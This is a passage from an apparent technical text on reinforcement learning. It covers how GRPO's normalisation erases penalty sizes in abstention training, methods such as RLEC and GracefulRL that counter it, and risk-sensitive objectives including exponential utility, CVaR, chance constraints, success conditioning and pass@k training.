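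Methods differ in how they estimate the expected reward. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, compare three of them. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward. RLOO has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer with the average of the others. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), also compares answers to the same question, but it then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

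advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a model gives eight answers to a question, two right and six wrong, and a right answer earns 1.

| Cost of an error | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantages without division (right, wrong) | Advantages under GRPO (right, wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.75, −0.25 | 1.73, −0.58 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.73, −0.58 |
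| 9 | −6.5 | 4.33 | 7.5, −2.5 | 1.73, −0.58 |

Under GRPO, the advantages are the same whether an error costs 0, 1 or 9. In any group with only two different rewards, if a fraction ρ of the answers get the higher one, the advantages are

√((1 − ρ)/ρ) and −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)).

The rewards themselves no longer appear in the formula, and the same happens when a designer adds several rewards together. *GDPO* (2026) points out that a pair of answers scoring 0 and 1 gets the same advantages as a pair scoring 0 and 2.

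Subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive one, a positive affine transformation, leaves every choice between gambles unchanged only if the constants are the same for every outcome. Pop-Art, the method for Atari games, uses one mean and one standard deviation for a whole game, but GRPO calculates new ones for each group, so they depend on that group's outcomes.

The delivery robot shows how this can affect a gamble. Suppose eight copies of the robot set out each morning and all meet the same ice. Some try the path and the others use the gate. The gate always earns 10, while the path earns 100 on a good morning and −10 on a bad one. Each morning produces only two different rewards, so for a given split between path and gate, the advantage of the path has the same size every morning. It is positive on good mornings and negative on bad ones, so the robots learn to take the path only if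 good mornings are more common than bad ones.

When one morning in five is good, the robots learn to use the gate, although the path has the higher expected return (12 against 10). If 60 per cent of mornings were good and the reward for a wreck were −1,000, they would learn to take the path, although its expected return would be −340. The break-even probability is now 50 per cent, whatever break-even point the designer intended. If each robot met its own patch of ice, many groups would contain all three rewards, and training would keep some information about their sizes.

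Bereket and Leskovec found this kind of distortion in models that predict the probability of a random event. All the predictions in a group were scored against the same outcome, and each prediction's reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to that outcome. In a simulation, GRPO drove predictions to 99 per cent for every event with a true probability above one half, and to 1 per cent for every event below it. They also trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict whether disturbing a gene would strongly affect a cell. Its stated probabilities were off by an average of 29 percentage points under GRPO, and by 4 or less under PPO, RLOO, or GRPO without the division.

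This happens because, once most predictions are confident, an unexpected outcome produces widely spread rewards. GRPO divides by that spread, which shrinks the penalty for confident mistakes. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast world events, also leaves out the division and shows that it can make forecasts too cautious as well as too confident.

Division keeps the updates for different questions to a similar size. Ordinary right-or-wrong rewards have no penalty size for division to remove, but according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it still gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, because their rewards vary little.

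### A model that ignores the target

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train one model to follow any confidence target. They called the method explicit risk thresholding (ERT). For each training question, they drew a random target between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt and set the penalty to match. They trained a small model on mathematics with GRPO and tested it on AIME 2024, an American high-school competition.

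The model abstained about equally often whatever the target. Even at a target of 0, where wrong guesses aren't penalised, it abstained too much and often scored below a model trained only on correctness. At a target of 1, it still gave wrong answers. Wu and colleagues thought the wide range of targets made optimisation noisy, and they then trained the model to state its confidence instead. Mohamadi and colleagues suggested that one model may not have the capacity to handle every penalty.

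In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, Zefeng He and colleagues blame the division by the group's standard deviation. They repeated ERT and counted how many different rewards each group of eight answers contained. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. If there are only two different rewards, the size of the penalty has no effect on the advantages. For example, in a group with two abstentions and six errors, an abstention has an advantage of 1.73 whether the target is 10 or 90 per cent.

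The advantages still depend partly on the target only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. With two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, raising the penalty from 1 to 9 raises the advantage of abstaining from 0.30 to 0.89. Such groups were rare at the start of training and became rarer. Even with sixteen answers sampled per question instead of eight, the model's behaviour barely depended on the target.

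The lost penalty can leave a model answering too often or too rarely. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* analyses a model that hardly ever answers. A group of eight then contains at most one answer, which has an advantage of 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong. Answering therefore becomes more common whenever the model is right more than half the time, even if the designer set a penalty of 9 to require 90 per cent accuracy.

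At the other extreme, *EchoSpec* (2026) trained search agents with a penalty of only 0.1 for a wrong answer. With the division, the agents were abstaining on 61 to 79 per cent of answerable questions within 50 training steps. Without the division, the penalty controlled how often they abstained.

### Keeping the size of the penalty

RLEC (reinforcement learning with explicit confidence targets), the method developed by He and colleagues, subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so a larger penalty produces larger advantages. This also exposes training to the sharp swings that large penalties cause at high targets.

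RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards for a question with target p by (1 − p)ᵇ, the factor described earlier. The table gives the rewards for right and wrong answers, and abstaining always earns 0.

| Target p | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1, −0.11 | 0.95, −0.11 | 0.9, −0.1 |
| 50% | 1, −1 | 0.71, −0.71 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| 90% | 1, −9 | 0.32, −2.85 | 0.1, −0.9 |

In each row, the ratio of the penalty to the reward stays the same, so the best decision does too. But a single network learns from all the rows at once, and the factor determines how strongly each row affects it. The penalty for an error at the 90 per cent target is 81 times as large as at the 10 per cent target when b = 0, and 9 times as large when b = 1.

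A high b also makes it harder for the model to learn that targets matter. At b = 1, a right answer always earns 1 point more than a wrong one, so in a group without abstentions the target doesn't affect the advantages, even without the division. RLEC starts at b = 0, when the model most needs to learn that targets matter, and raises b steadily to 1 by the end of training to stabilize the updates.

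He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 questions, half mathematics and half from HotpotQA, with targets from 0 to 90 per cent. Across eight benchmarks, the average abstention rate rose from about 19 to 49 per cent as the target rose from 10 to 90 per cent, and accuracy on answered questions rose from about 68 to 81 per cent. Models trained with ERT, with TruthRL's fixed penalty or for correctness alone hardly changed.

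The model responded to the target, but its accuracy was 81 per cent rather than the 90 per cent requested, so it was still answering too often. The shortfall depended heavily on the subject. Accuracy met every target on two mathematics benchmarks, but on a version of SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, it fell short by an average of 38 percentage points across the targets. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the average shortfall was 37 points. Training on mathematics and on passages with missing information evidently did not teach the models to recognise which facts they lacked.

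The evidence for removing the division is stronger than the evidence for the schedule. When the researchers put the division back into RLEC, the model behaved almost the same way at every target. With b fixed at 0, the model distinguished the targets early but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply, and with b fixed at 1 it never distinguished them. But with b fixed at 0.5, the model took longer to distinguish the targets and ended with a smaller average shortfall than with the schedule (9 points against 11). The schedule's advantage was slightly higher accuracy when the model had to answer every question (46.6 per cent against 45.8). The researchers trained each version only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

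Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested the b = 1 rewards separately in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. They trained Qwen3-14B without the division on trivia questions. In one version the reward followed the requested target, and in another it always assumed a target of 75 per cent. The first version scored higher in two of three training runs and lower in the third, so the result was inconclusive. In both versions, raising the requested target from 65 to 85 per cent reduced the share of questions answered by only about 2 percentage points. Training lasted only 252 updates, but the result suggests that removing the division is not enough by itself.

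Terven and colleagues had more success when they left the answering model unchanged and trained a second model to decide which answers to show. Compared with a filter based on the original model's own confidence, the second model raised the share of trivia questions answered from 20 to 31 per cent and cut the error rate among those answers from 23 to 14.5 per cent. On another set of questions, it scored slightly worse than a policy of always abstaining.

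### When one option takes over

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026), training starts to miss the intended odds when the model almost always makes the same choice. The model earns 1 for success, c for a safe fallback such as abstaining, and 0 for an error, so an attempt breaks even with the fallback when its probability of success is c.

Let a be the probability that the model attempts the task and q its chance of success if it does. Its expected reward is

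c + a(q − c).

The model controls a through an internal score v, with a = 1/(1 + exp(−v)). Raising v changes the expected reward at a rate of

a(1 − a)(q − c).

The last factor has the right sign, so the gradient favours attempting whenever q is above c. But the first two factors make the gradient tiny if the model nearly always does the same thing. At a = 0.5, they multiply to 0.25. At a = 0.001, they multiply to about 0.001, so training corrects a mistaken policy 250 times more slowly. Arora and colleagues prove a general version for three outcomes, in which the gradient shrinks at least in proportion to the probability of the other two outcomes as the probability of one approaches 1.

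This matters because the better option can change during training. Like the self-driving car that parks because it can't yet drive, a model that succeeds 20 per cent of the time will learn to take a fallback worth 0.4, even if practice would have raised that rate to 80 per cent. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) describes this as a race between improving the solver and suppressing its attempts.

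*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics with GRPO and found that a large penalty for wrong answers could make it stop answering almost entirely. The model initially got 70 per cent of its answers right, so answering everything would break even at a penalty of 2.34. It kept answering when the penalty was lower than that. At four times the break-even penalty, it abstained on at least 99 per cent of problems in both training runs, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. An agent that maximised its expected reward would have answered those problems and declined the uncertain ones.

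*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* found a similar collapse without GRPO's division. It used RLOO to train a model on a mixture of easy questions, which the model usually got right, and hard ones, which it usually got wrong. On 500 separate easy questions, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1 to below 0.01 within ten training steps, although it still got 94 to 97 per cent of them right when forced to answer. The model kept answering when the hard questions' influence on the reward updates was removed. It uses the same parameters for both kinds of question, so learning to decline the hard ones also made it decline the easy ones.

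A KL penalty for moving away from the original model did not prevent this collapse, because its gradient contains the same vanishing factor. The training curve can also hide the problem, because a model that loses points by guessing raises its average reward towards 0 as it stops answering, which looks like progress. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, also stopped answering within ten steps. It recovered after about 6,000 steps, so the collapse can be temporary, but few developers would wait that long.

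### Training with logarithms

Arora and colleagues propose GracefulRL, which replaces the expected reward with

(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log P(no error).

The slope of log P is 1/P, so the same increase in the probability of success raises log P more when success is rarer. This cancels the factor that made the ordinary gradient vanish. Only success counts at c = 0, and only the absence of errors at c = 1.

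The method samples a batch of attempts at each task. The successes share a total weight of 1 − c, so a single success in 64 attempts gets as much of that weight as 30 successes would get together. All attempts without an error, including the successes, share a total weight of c. The method then subtracts the average weight. A small constant in the denominators prevents rare events from causing very large updates.

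The logarithms also alter the odds. For a single task with a chance of success q below c, the best probability of attempting it under this objective is

a = (1 − c)/(1 − q).

At c = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the model should attempt the task 40 per cent of the time under GracefulRL and never under the expected reward. When q is above c, both objectives favour attempting every time. GracefulRL therefore keeps the same threshold for always attempting but allows some gambles below it. Training with limited samples only approximates these attempt rates.

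### Mazes, mathematics and mines

The first test was SafeMaze, in which a small network controls an agent in a 15 by 15 grid. The agent can try to reach a goal within 50 steps or take a clear passage to a safe square. Every maze has a route to the goal that fits the time limit, but hitting a wall or running out of time counts as an error.

| Reward for the safe square | Result of ordinary training (RLOO) |
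|---|---|
| 0.1 | Abandons the safe square and makes many errors |
| 0.2 | Reaches the goal sometimes, but mostly uses the safe square and soon stops improving |
| 0.3 or more | Always uses the safe square |

The agent's success rate before this training was close to 0.2, so its initial skill largely determined which option came to dominate. The result at 0.1 may not be a mistake, since under that reward one success makes up for nine errors. The collapse at 0.3 and above is a clearer failure, because a more skilled agent could earn more by heading for the goal. GRPO also collapsed at 0.4, the only reward it was tested with, and bonuses for random behaviour did not prevent the collapse with either method.

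GracefulRL learned useful policies across a range of fallback rewards. Over three training runs, it reached the goal more often at a given error rate than two stronger alternatives, one of which kept adjusting the fallback reward to the agent's current success rate. But it can still collapse. At a fallback reward of 0.8, it always chose the safe square when each update used 16 or 32 attempts, and it kept some successes only with 64. The proof that the gradient doesn't vanish applies to the exact average over all possible attempts, whereas each update uses only a sample. If a model succeeds once in a thousand tries, only 6 per cent of batches of 64 contain a success, and the rest give the weighting no success to reinforce.

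Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with five instructions, each paired with its own fallback reward, c. At c = 0, they instructed the model to be very optimistic and always attempt an answer, and at c = 0.8, to be quite careful and avoid guessing. On AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, switching from the optimistic instruction to the careful one cut errors from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent, while successes fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

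The baseline is the same trained model with a different instruction, so most of the improvement comes from not answering problems it would have got wrong. The careful setting still falls short of its intended odds. With 79.1 per cent errors, the optimistic setting can have solved at most 20.9 per cent of the problems, which means the careful one can have solved at most 17.8 per cent. At most two thirds of the careful setting's answers were right, although a fallback reward of 0.8 requires at least 80 per cent. With that reward, it averaged at most 0.76 points per problem, less than the 0.8 it would have received by always abstaining. It would still be useful to someone who minds errors a little less.

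Across four mathematics benchmarks, GracefulRL also solved more problems at a given error rate than an RLCR-trained model that abstained when its stated confidence was below a threshold. With c = 0.4, a smaller model trained with RLOO learned to abstain on every training problem. With GracefulRL, it solved 21 per cent of them and abstained on 58 per cent, averaging 0.44 points, compared with 0.40 for always abstaining.

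Adjusting the fallback reward during training led to the opposite failure. By about step 260, the smaller model abstained on fewer than 0.5 per cent of problems. The larger one first learned to abstain on roughly 30 per cent, then abruptly stopped doing so around step 850.

The last test used Minesweeper on a 6 by 6 board with six mines. Revealing a mine counted as an error, clearing every safe cell as a success, and running out of turns first as a fallback. After training on eight-turn games, a language model played 500 new boards with twelve turns each.

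| Method | Fallback reward | Error | Turns ran out | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxRL, which rewards only success | 0 | 17.0% | 15.6% | 67.4% |
| GracefulRL | 0.25 | 13.4% | 20.6% | 66.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.5 | 6.0% | 16.6% | 77.4% |
| GracefulRL | 0.75 | 5.6% | 20.8% | 73.6% |
| RLOO | 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The model trained with a fallback reward of 0.5 won more games and hit fewer mines than the model trained only to win. The win-only model made most of its errors late in the game, when it had little chance of finishing and nothing to lose by guessing. Arora and colleagues suggest that rewarding safe play also leads the model to positions that are easier to finish.

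The boards may have favoured caution. The researchers kept only boards that a player can clear without guessing, so hitting a mine always results from a mistake in reasoning. On ordinary boards, which sometimes force a guess, a fallback reward might lose the model more wins. The model could also use up its turns by choosing cells that were already visible, a safe option that many real tasks don't offer.

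### Two faults in the same training

GRPO's division makes a model behave the same way at every target. A vanishing gradient causes a different failure, keeping the model at one extreme. RLOO doesn't use the division and still collapsed in the maze, in mathematics and in Minesweeper, so removing the division doesn't prevent this second failure.

RLEC, however, uses the ordinary gradient and did not collapse. One possible reason is its mixture of targets. A tenth of its training questions had a target of 0 and the rest were spread evenly up to 90 per cent, so the model always had many questions on which answering was worthwhile. He and colleagues did not test whether RLEC would still avoid collapse with a single strict target or with a model that starts out failing nearly every question. They tested only questions with a checkable answer, where the model makes one decision.

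Arora and colleagues tested sequences of decisions and weak starting policies, but stated the desired caution in words and compared success with error rates. They did not check whether accuracy on the answered problems reached the level implied by each fallback reward. They also did not test coding agents, long tasks or training on data from older versions of the model. Neither paper compares RLEC with GracefulRL, so it is unknown which would come closer to a requested accuracy when both start from the same weak model.

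## Changing the objective instead of the rewards

Most of the agents described so far maximise expected return, and their designers changed their behaviour by changing the rewards. A designer can also keep the rewards and change the objective, so that the agent weighs good outcomes against bad ones differently. GracefulRL did this to keep training from stalling, but most such objectives are meant to control risk.

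The delivery robot's original choice is a convenient test. The robot earns 100 for reaching the door, 10 for reaching the gate and −10 for a wreck, and it has a 20 per cent chance of reaching the door if it takes the path.

### Three objectives for one gamble

Exponential utility replaces the average return with

value = (1/β) × log E[exp(βG)],

where G is the return, E stands for the average and β is the risk parameter. A negative β gives extra weight to low returns and makes the agent risk-averse. A positive β makes it risk-seeking, and as β approaches 0 the value approaches the ordinary average. Maddison, Lawson and colleagues (2017), in *Particle Value Functions*, give an approximation for small β, which is the average plus β/2 times the variance. The path's return has a variance of 1,936, so at β = −0.001 the approximation gives 11.03. The exact value is 11.05.

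This objective depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every return by ten has the same effect inside the exponential as multiplying β by ten:

value of 10G at β = 10 × (value of G at 10β).

At β = −0.001, the robot takes the path, which is worth 11.05 against 10 for the gate. If the designer multiplies all the rewards by ten, the path is worth 43 and the gate 100, so the robot takes the gate. The designer has to divide β by ten to keep the original choice.

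Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return in the worst fraction α of episodes. As *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) explains, it equals the ordinary average at α = 1 and the worst possible return at α = 0. The worst 10 per cent of trips along the path are all wrecks, so the path's CVaR at that level is −10. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies every CVaR by ten, so it does not change the agent's choice.

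A chance constraint keeps the average as the goal but limits the probability of failure. Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

maximise E[G], subject to P(G ≤ R_min) ≤ ε,

where R_min marks an unacceptable return and ε is the highest acceptable probability of one. If R_min is −10 and ε is 5 per cent, the path's 80 per cent chance of a wreck rules it out.

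| Objective | Path | Gate | Choice | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 12 | 10 | path | 18% |
| Exponential utility, β = 0.01 | 23.7 | 10 | path | 11% |
| Exponential utility, β = −0.001 | 11.05 | 10 | path | 19% |
| Exponential utility, β = −0.01 | 4.3 | 10 | gate | 27% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −10 | 10 | gate | 92% |
| Wreck at most 5% of the time | ruled out | 10 | gate | 95% |

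For a gamble with two outcomes, the break-even probability under CVaR is 1 − α(1 − p*), where p* is the break-even probability under expected return. CVaR depends only on the worst share of outcomes, so the robot would refuse the path even if the door were worth a million points. The chance constraint doesn't account for how far below the limit a failure falls. It also allows a robot that can choose at random to gamble occasionally. Taking the path with probability 1/16 keeps the chance of a wreck at exactly 5 per cent, which the constraint permits, and raises the average return slightly above the gate's.

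### A cautious agent on a small grid

Théate and Ernst tested a risk-averse agent on a grid of nine squares with two goals at equal distances. One goal gives a reward of about 0.3. The other gives about +1 with 75 per cent probability and −1 otherwise, which averages 0.5. The moves to either goal subtract about 0.2 in total.

Their agent learns the whole distribution of returns for each action, where an ordinary agent learns only the average. It then picks the action with the highest score:

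score = w × average + (1 − w) × tail.

The tail can be measured by the CVaR or by the value at risk (VaR), the return at the top of the worst 10 per cent. The experiments use VaR with w set to 0.5 and compare the agent with DQN, which maximises expected return.

| Environment | DQN: average | DQN: VaR | Risk-averse: average | Risk-averse: VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals, random reward | 0.30 | −1.25 | 0.10 | −0.13 |
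| Two goals, random wind | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| One goal, trap and wind | 0.35 | −1.03 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

On the first grid, DQN takes the gamble and the risk-averse agent chooses the goal worth 0.3. By these figures, the risk-averse agent would switch to the gamble if w were above about 0.85. On the third grid, the risk-averse agent gives up less than 0.02 points on average and avoids most of the loss in the tail. VaR does not measure the size of losses beyond its cutoff, so a 5 per cent chance of losing a million points would not change the 10 per cent VaR, although it would dominate the CVaR.

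### What the agent has already spent

In *Utility-Based Planning* (1993), Koenig and Simmons wanted planning programs to handle attitudes to risk. In one of their examples, a slightly slow robot is in a race where only first place counts, so it should take chances, as the losing soccer team did.

Replacing the cost of each step with its utility and then planning as before fails because the utility of a total usually differs from the sum of the utilities. Suppose an agent's utility is minus the square root of its total cost. If it has already incurred a cost of 0.1, it prefers an even chance of adding 0.1 or 1 to the certainty of adding 0.48. If it has already incurred a cost of 1, it prefers the certainty. Its best action therefore depends on the cost already incurred as well as on its current position.

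With exponential utility, past costs don't affect which option is best, because they multiply the utility of every option by the same factor. Koenig and Simmons use this property to turn risk-seeking planning into an ordinary planning problem. If utility halves with every minute, each minute acts like a coin toss that can end the attempt. A one-minute move that works 10 per cent of the time becomes a move with a 5 per cent chance of working, a 45 per cent chance of failing and a 50 per cent chance of reaching a dead end. A planner that maximises the probability of reaching the goal in this altered problem also maximises expected utility in the original.

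One test of the method used a robot arm that had to arrange coloured blocks. Painting a block took three minutes and always worked, while moving one took a minute and worked 10 per cent of the time. The safest plan took exactly six minutes. The riskiest averaged 21 minutes but could finish in three. With time in minutes, the planner chose the safest plan up to a β of 0.93, the riskiest above about 4.59, and a plan that averaged 19.3 minutes in between. If the designer measured time in seconds, these thresholds would be sixty times smaller.

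Strong attitudes to risk produced odd results. If utility halves every minute, an agent prefers a 50 per cent chance of finishing in one minute and otherwise never finishing, worth 0.25, to a certain finish in three minutes, worth 0.125. This utility levels off as a saturating reward does, so never finishing, which counts as 0, is hardly worse than a long delay. If the penalty instead doubles every minute, retrying a move that fails at least half the time has an infinite expected penalty, so a strongly risk-averse agent can be unable to choose between a move that fails 60 per cent of the time and one that fails 90 per cent of the time.

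### Why a new reward usually cannot do the same

A designer might hope to keep an ordinary learning method and write the caution into a new reward function, whose return would be a concave function of the old one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that this is usually impossible. If two reward functions rank all sequences of events in the same order, one return must equal the other times a positive number plus a constant. That rules out exponential, logarithmic and quadratic utilities of the return. The theorem makes three assumptions:

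- The reward at each step depends only on the current state and action.
- Both returns use the same fixed discount factor of at least 0.5. The proof needs this minimum, though the result may hold without it.
- The rankings agree on every endless sequence of states and actions, including sequences that the environment makes impossible.

The proof treats a return as a weighted sum of how often each state-action pair occurs, with later occurrences discounted. When the discount factor is at least 0.5, an agent can switch between two steps so as to divide the total discounted weight between them in any proportion, much as binary digits can represent any fraction. Two weighted sums that rank all these mixtures the same way can differ only by a scaling factor and an added constant.

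If a robot makes two deliveries worth 100 each and the designer wants to score it by the square root of the total, its score should be 10 after the first delivery and 14.1 after the second. The second delivery should therefore add 4.1, but a reward that depends only on whether a parcel is at the door is the same for both deliveries.

The third assumption leaves an exception for environments that branch like a tree, where each final state has only one history. There, the designer can transform the return freely. The robot's single deliveries are the simplest case, so cubing three rewards was enough to cube its returns. In a larger environment, the designer would need to know all the branches in advance, and the rewards would not carry over to another environment. Skalse and Abate also note that any fixed, non-random policy is optimal under some reward, for instance one that gives 0 for the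 intended action and −1 for any other. But to write that reward, the designer would already have to know the cautious policy.

The theorem requires a fixed discount factor, so it does not apply to the method of Koenig and Simmons. In their method, a chance of ending the attempt acts as a discount factor that depends on the cost of each step.

Adding past reward to the state also avoids the problem. For a utility function f and no discounting, the new reward is

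f(total so far + reward) − f(total so far).

These differences add up to f(final total) − f(0), so an agent that maximises their expected sum also maximises expected utility. The delivery robot gets 10 for its first parcel and 4.1 for its second. The theorem no longer applies, because the running total rules out most of the sequences the theorem would have to cover. With discounting, the state also needs the discount factor accumulated so far, as *Beyond CVaR* (2025) explains.

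CVaR needs one more step, because the agent doesn't know in advance which returns will fall among the worst. A standard formula turns this into a search for a threshold b:

CVaR = the highest value, over all b, of b − E[max(b − G, 0)]/α.

For each b, the agent tries to minimise its average shortfall below b. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses this method with rewards learned from people. The agent starts with b and subtracts each reward, so the remainder is how much it still needs. This remainder is added to the state, and *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) calls it a budget. Learning is slow because the shortfall is known only at the end. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) describes recent work that spreads the signal over earlier steps. The budget also makes the state larger, as happened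 in the pizza-delivery test.

### Copying lucky successes

Some methods make an agent risk-seeking without anyone intending it. The Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, learns from recorded episodes to predict the next action given the return that followed. The user then asks for a high return to get good behaviour.

Suppose the path now succeeds only 5 per cent of the time, so that its average return is −4.5, and the records contain equal numbers of trips to the gate and along the path. Every recorded return of 100 came from the path, so a robot asked for 100 will always take it, however rarely it succeeds. More data would not help, because the records are already accurate and the robot has learned from them which action preceded a success instead of how often that action succeeds.

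*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a published gambling example with the same result. It also reports a proof that the method finds the best policy only under strong conditions, including an almost deterministic environment. In games, the luck may come from the opponent. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a high return may only mean that the other player was weak.

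Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, shows that copying successes is safe if "success" matches the real objective. The new policy multiplies the old probability of each action by

(chance of success after the action) / (overall chance of success).

This never lowers the chance of success, but it may barely raise it. Suppose two actions succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, and the old policy picks each equally often. The new policy picks the better action 50.5 per cent of the time, which closes only 1 per cent of the gap between the old policy's success rate and the best policy's.

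The robot gambles because only high returns count as successes. Russo instead rescales returns to run from 0 to 1 and labels each episode a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. Reaching the door then always counts as a success, a wreck never does, and the gate does 18 per cent of the time, which is the break-even probability. When the path has a 5 per cent chance of reaching the door, the robot now takes it on 22 per cent of deliveries instead of all of them, and repeating the procedure would reduce that further.

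A threshold can still speed up learning if it isn't too high. Russo considers 100 options, of which one reliably gives a reward of about 0.9 and the rest average 0.5 but often give rewards close to 0 or 1. At a threshold of 0.8, the reliable option succeeds 92 per cent of the time and a typical volatile one 30 per cent. At 0.99, the figures are 1.5 and 6 per cent, so copying successes favours the volatile options.

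Text generation has no such randomness in its environment, because each word a language model picks is added to the text unchanged. A model that repeats the words of a correct answer gets the same correct answer, so this kind of training suits language models better than robots on ice.

### Planning as if the environment will help

Control as inference treats choosing an action as a problem of explaining evidence. The designer supposes that the agent has behaved optimally and asks which actions probably led there. In the exact version, each course of events gets a weight equal to its probability times exp(total reward). The value of an action is then

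log E[exp(G)],

which is exponential utility with β = 1.

In a deterministic environment this does no harm, but on the ice it gives the path a value of 98.4, and the robot would take the path even if its chance of success were one in a million. The calculation assumes that everything went well, and revises the probability that the ice holds along with the probabilities of the robot's actions. The robot therefore plans as if the ice will hold. Dividing all the rewards by 1,000 would bring the break-even probability back to 17 per cent, so the reward scale here determines how much risk the robot accepts.

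Russo explains that the usual remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and adjust only the policy. This leads to methods such as soft actor-critic, which take the ordinary average over the environment's chance events.

An agent can also learn this mistake from experience. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues argue in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) that an agent becomes risk-seeking if something in its training environment anticipates its plans and helps them succeed. For example, a robot that trained with an assistant salting the icy path ahead of it would later step too readily onto untreated ice.

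Risk-seeking is useful when an agent rarely succeeds only because it is still unskilled. Maddison and colleagues trained agents on a version of the cliff task. No agent that maximised expected return solved it, even with 64 simulated agents gathering experience. Agents with higher values of β explored more widely and eventually solved it. Maddison and colleagues expect risk-seeking to help most in deterministic environments, where an agent can repeat a lucky discovery exactly. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a similar bias to groups of agents by giving exponentially more weight to actions that did better than average.

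### Training for the best of several attempts

Developers often let a language model answer a question several times and keep the best answer. If each attempt is right with probability w, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, known as pass@k, is

1 − (1 − w)ᵏ.

With graded rewards, the equivalent objective is the highest reward among the k attempts. *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) shows how this changes the preferred policy. In its example, one policy has an average reward of 6 and the other 5, but the best of two attempts averages 6 for the first and 7.5 for the second. These figures would result if the first policy always earned 6 and the second had an even chance of earning 0 or 10.

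Counting only the delivery robot's best attempt makes it take more risk. The break-even probability for the path falls from 18 per cent with one attempt to just under 10 per cent with two and 2 per cent with ten. This objective makes sense if the wrecks happen in a simulator and the customer sees only the successful run, but not on a real path, where someone has to pay for every wreck.

*RSPO* multiplies the reinforcement for a correct answer by k(1 − w)ᵏ⁻¹, where k is the number of attempts and w is the model's chance of answering correctly on each one. With ten attempts, the multiplier is about 9 for a question the model gets right 1 per cent of the time and 0.02 for one it gets right half the time. Training therefore concentrates on hard questions and has little effect on answers that are already moderately reliable. In tests on mathematics, the method worked best when k was the same in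 training and evaluation.

Whether this also improves single answers depends on the method. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that training on pass@k made a model explore more varied answers, which improved its performance. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some other methods matched its results over 32 attempts but did much worse with a single attempt. Setting its risk parameter to 2 balanced the two measures. Starting with a higher value and lowering it during training did not improve single answers.

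Best-of-k training suits problems with a reliable checker, such as a program's tests or a formal proof, because the checker discards the failures. Without a checker, a user who asks a factual question and gets a single answer may get a wrong one. Pass@k doesn't penalize wrong answers, so it rewards guessing just as right-or-wrong grading does, and it also rewards varying the guesses across attempts.

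### Are separate risk objectives necessary?

One side of the dispute holds that risk-sensitive objectives are unnecessary if the rewards are right. A reward that reflects the full harm of a wreck already makes the agent as cautious as the designer wants, and penalising risk again would count the harm twice. Koenig and Simmons prefer expected utility because it follows from a few simple axioms. Other measures of risk can behave strangely. For example, an agent that subtracts the variance from the average would turn down a free 50% chance of winning 10 points, because the variance is 25 and the average is only 5. Exponential utility and CVaR don't have this fault.

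For a single gamble, a penalty can also reproduce the other objectives. With a wreck at −1,000, expected return has the same 92 per cent break-even probability as CVaR at 10 per cent, and with a wreck at −1,700 it matches the 5 per cent limit on failure. They no longer match if the door's reward rises to 1,000. The robot with the −1,000 penalty then needs only a 51 per cent chance of success, while the CVaR robot still needs 90 per cent and the limit still requires 95. A supporter of expected return would accept the lower figure because a more valuable delivery justifies more risk. Someone who doubts the designer's reward values would prefer CVaR or the failure limit, because they make the robot's caution depend less on those values.

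The other side argues that designers seldom get the rewards right and that rewards can't express every reasonable preference. Skalse and Abate conclude that careful reward design is sometimes not enough, although adding past reward to the state answers part of their objection. The Allais choices are a harder case, because no reward that depends only on the money can reproduce them. They can be reproduced by an objective that gives equal weight to the average outcome and the average of the worst 10 per cent of outcomes. It scores the certain $2,400 above the first lottery, at 2,400 against 2,284.5, and in the second choice it scores the chance of $2,500 above the chance of $2,400, at 412.5 against 408. Whether an agent should have such preferences depends on whether its preferences should satisfy independence, which people have long disagreed about.

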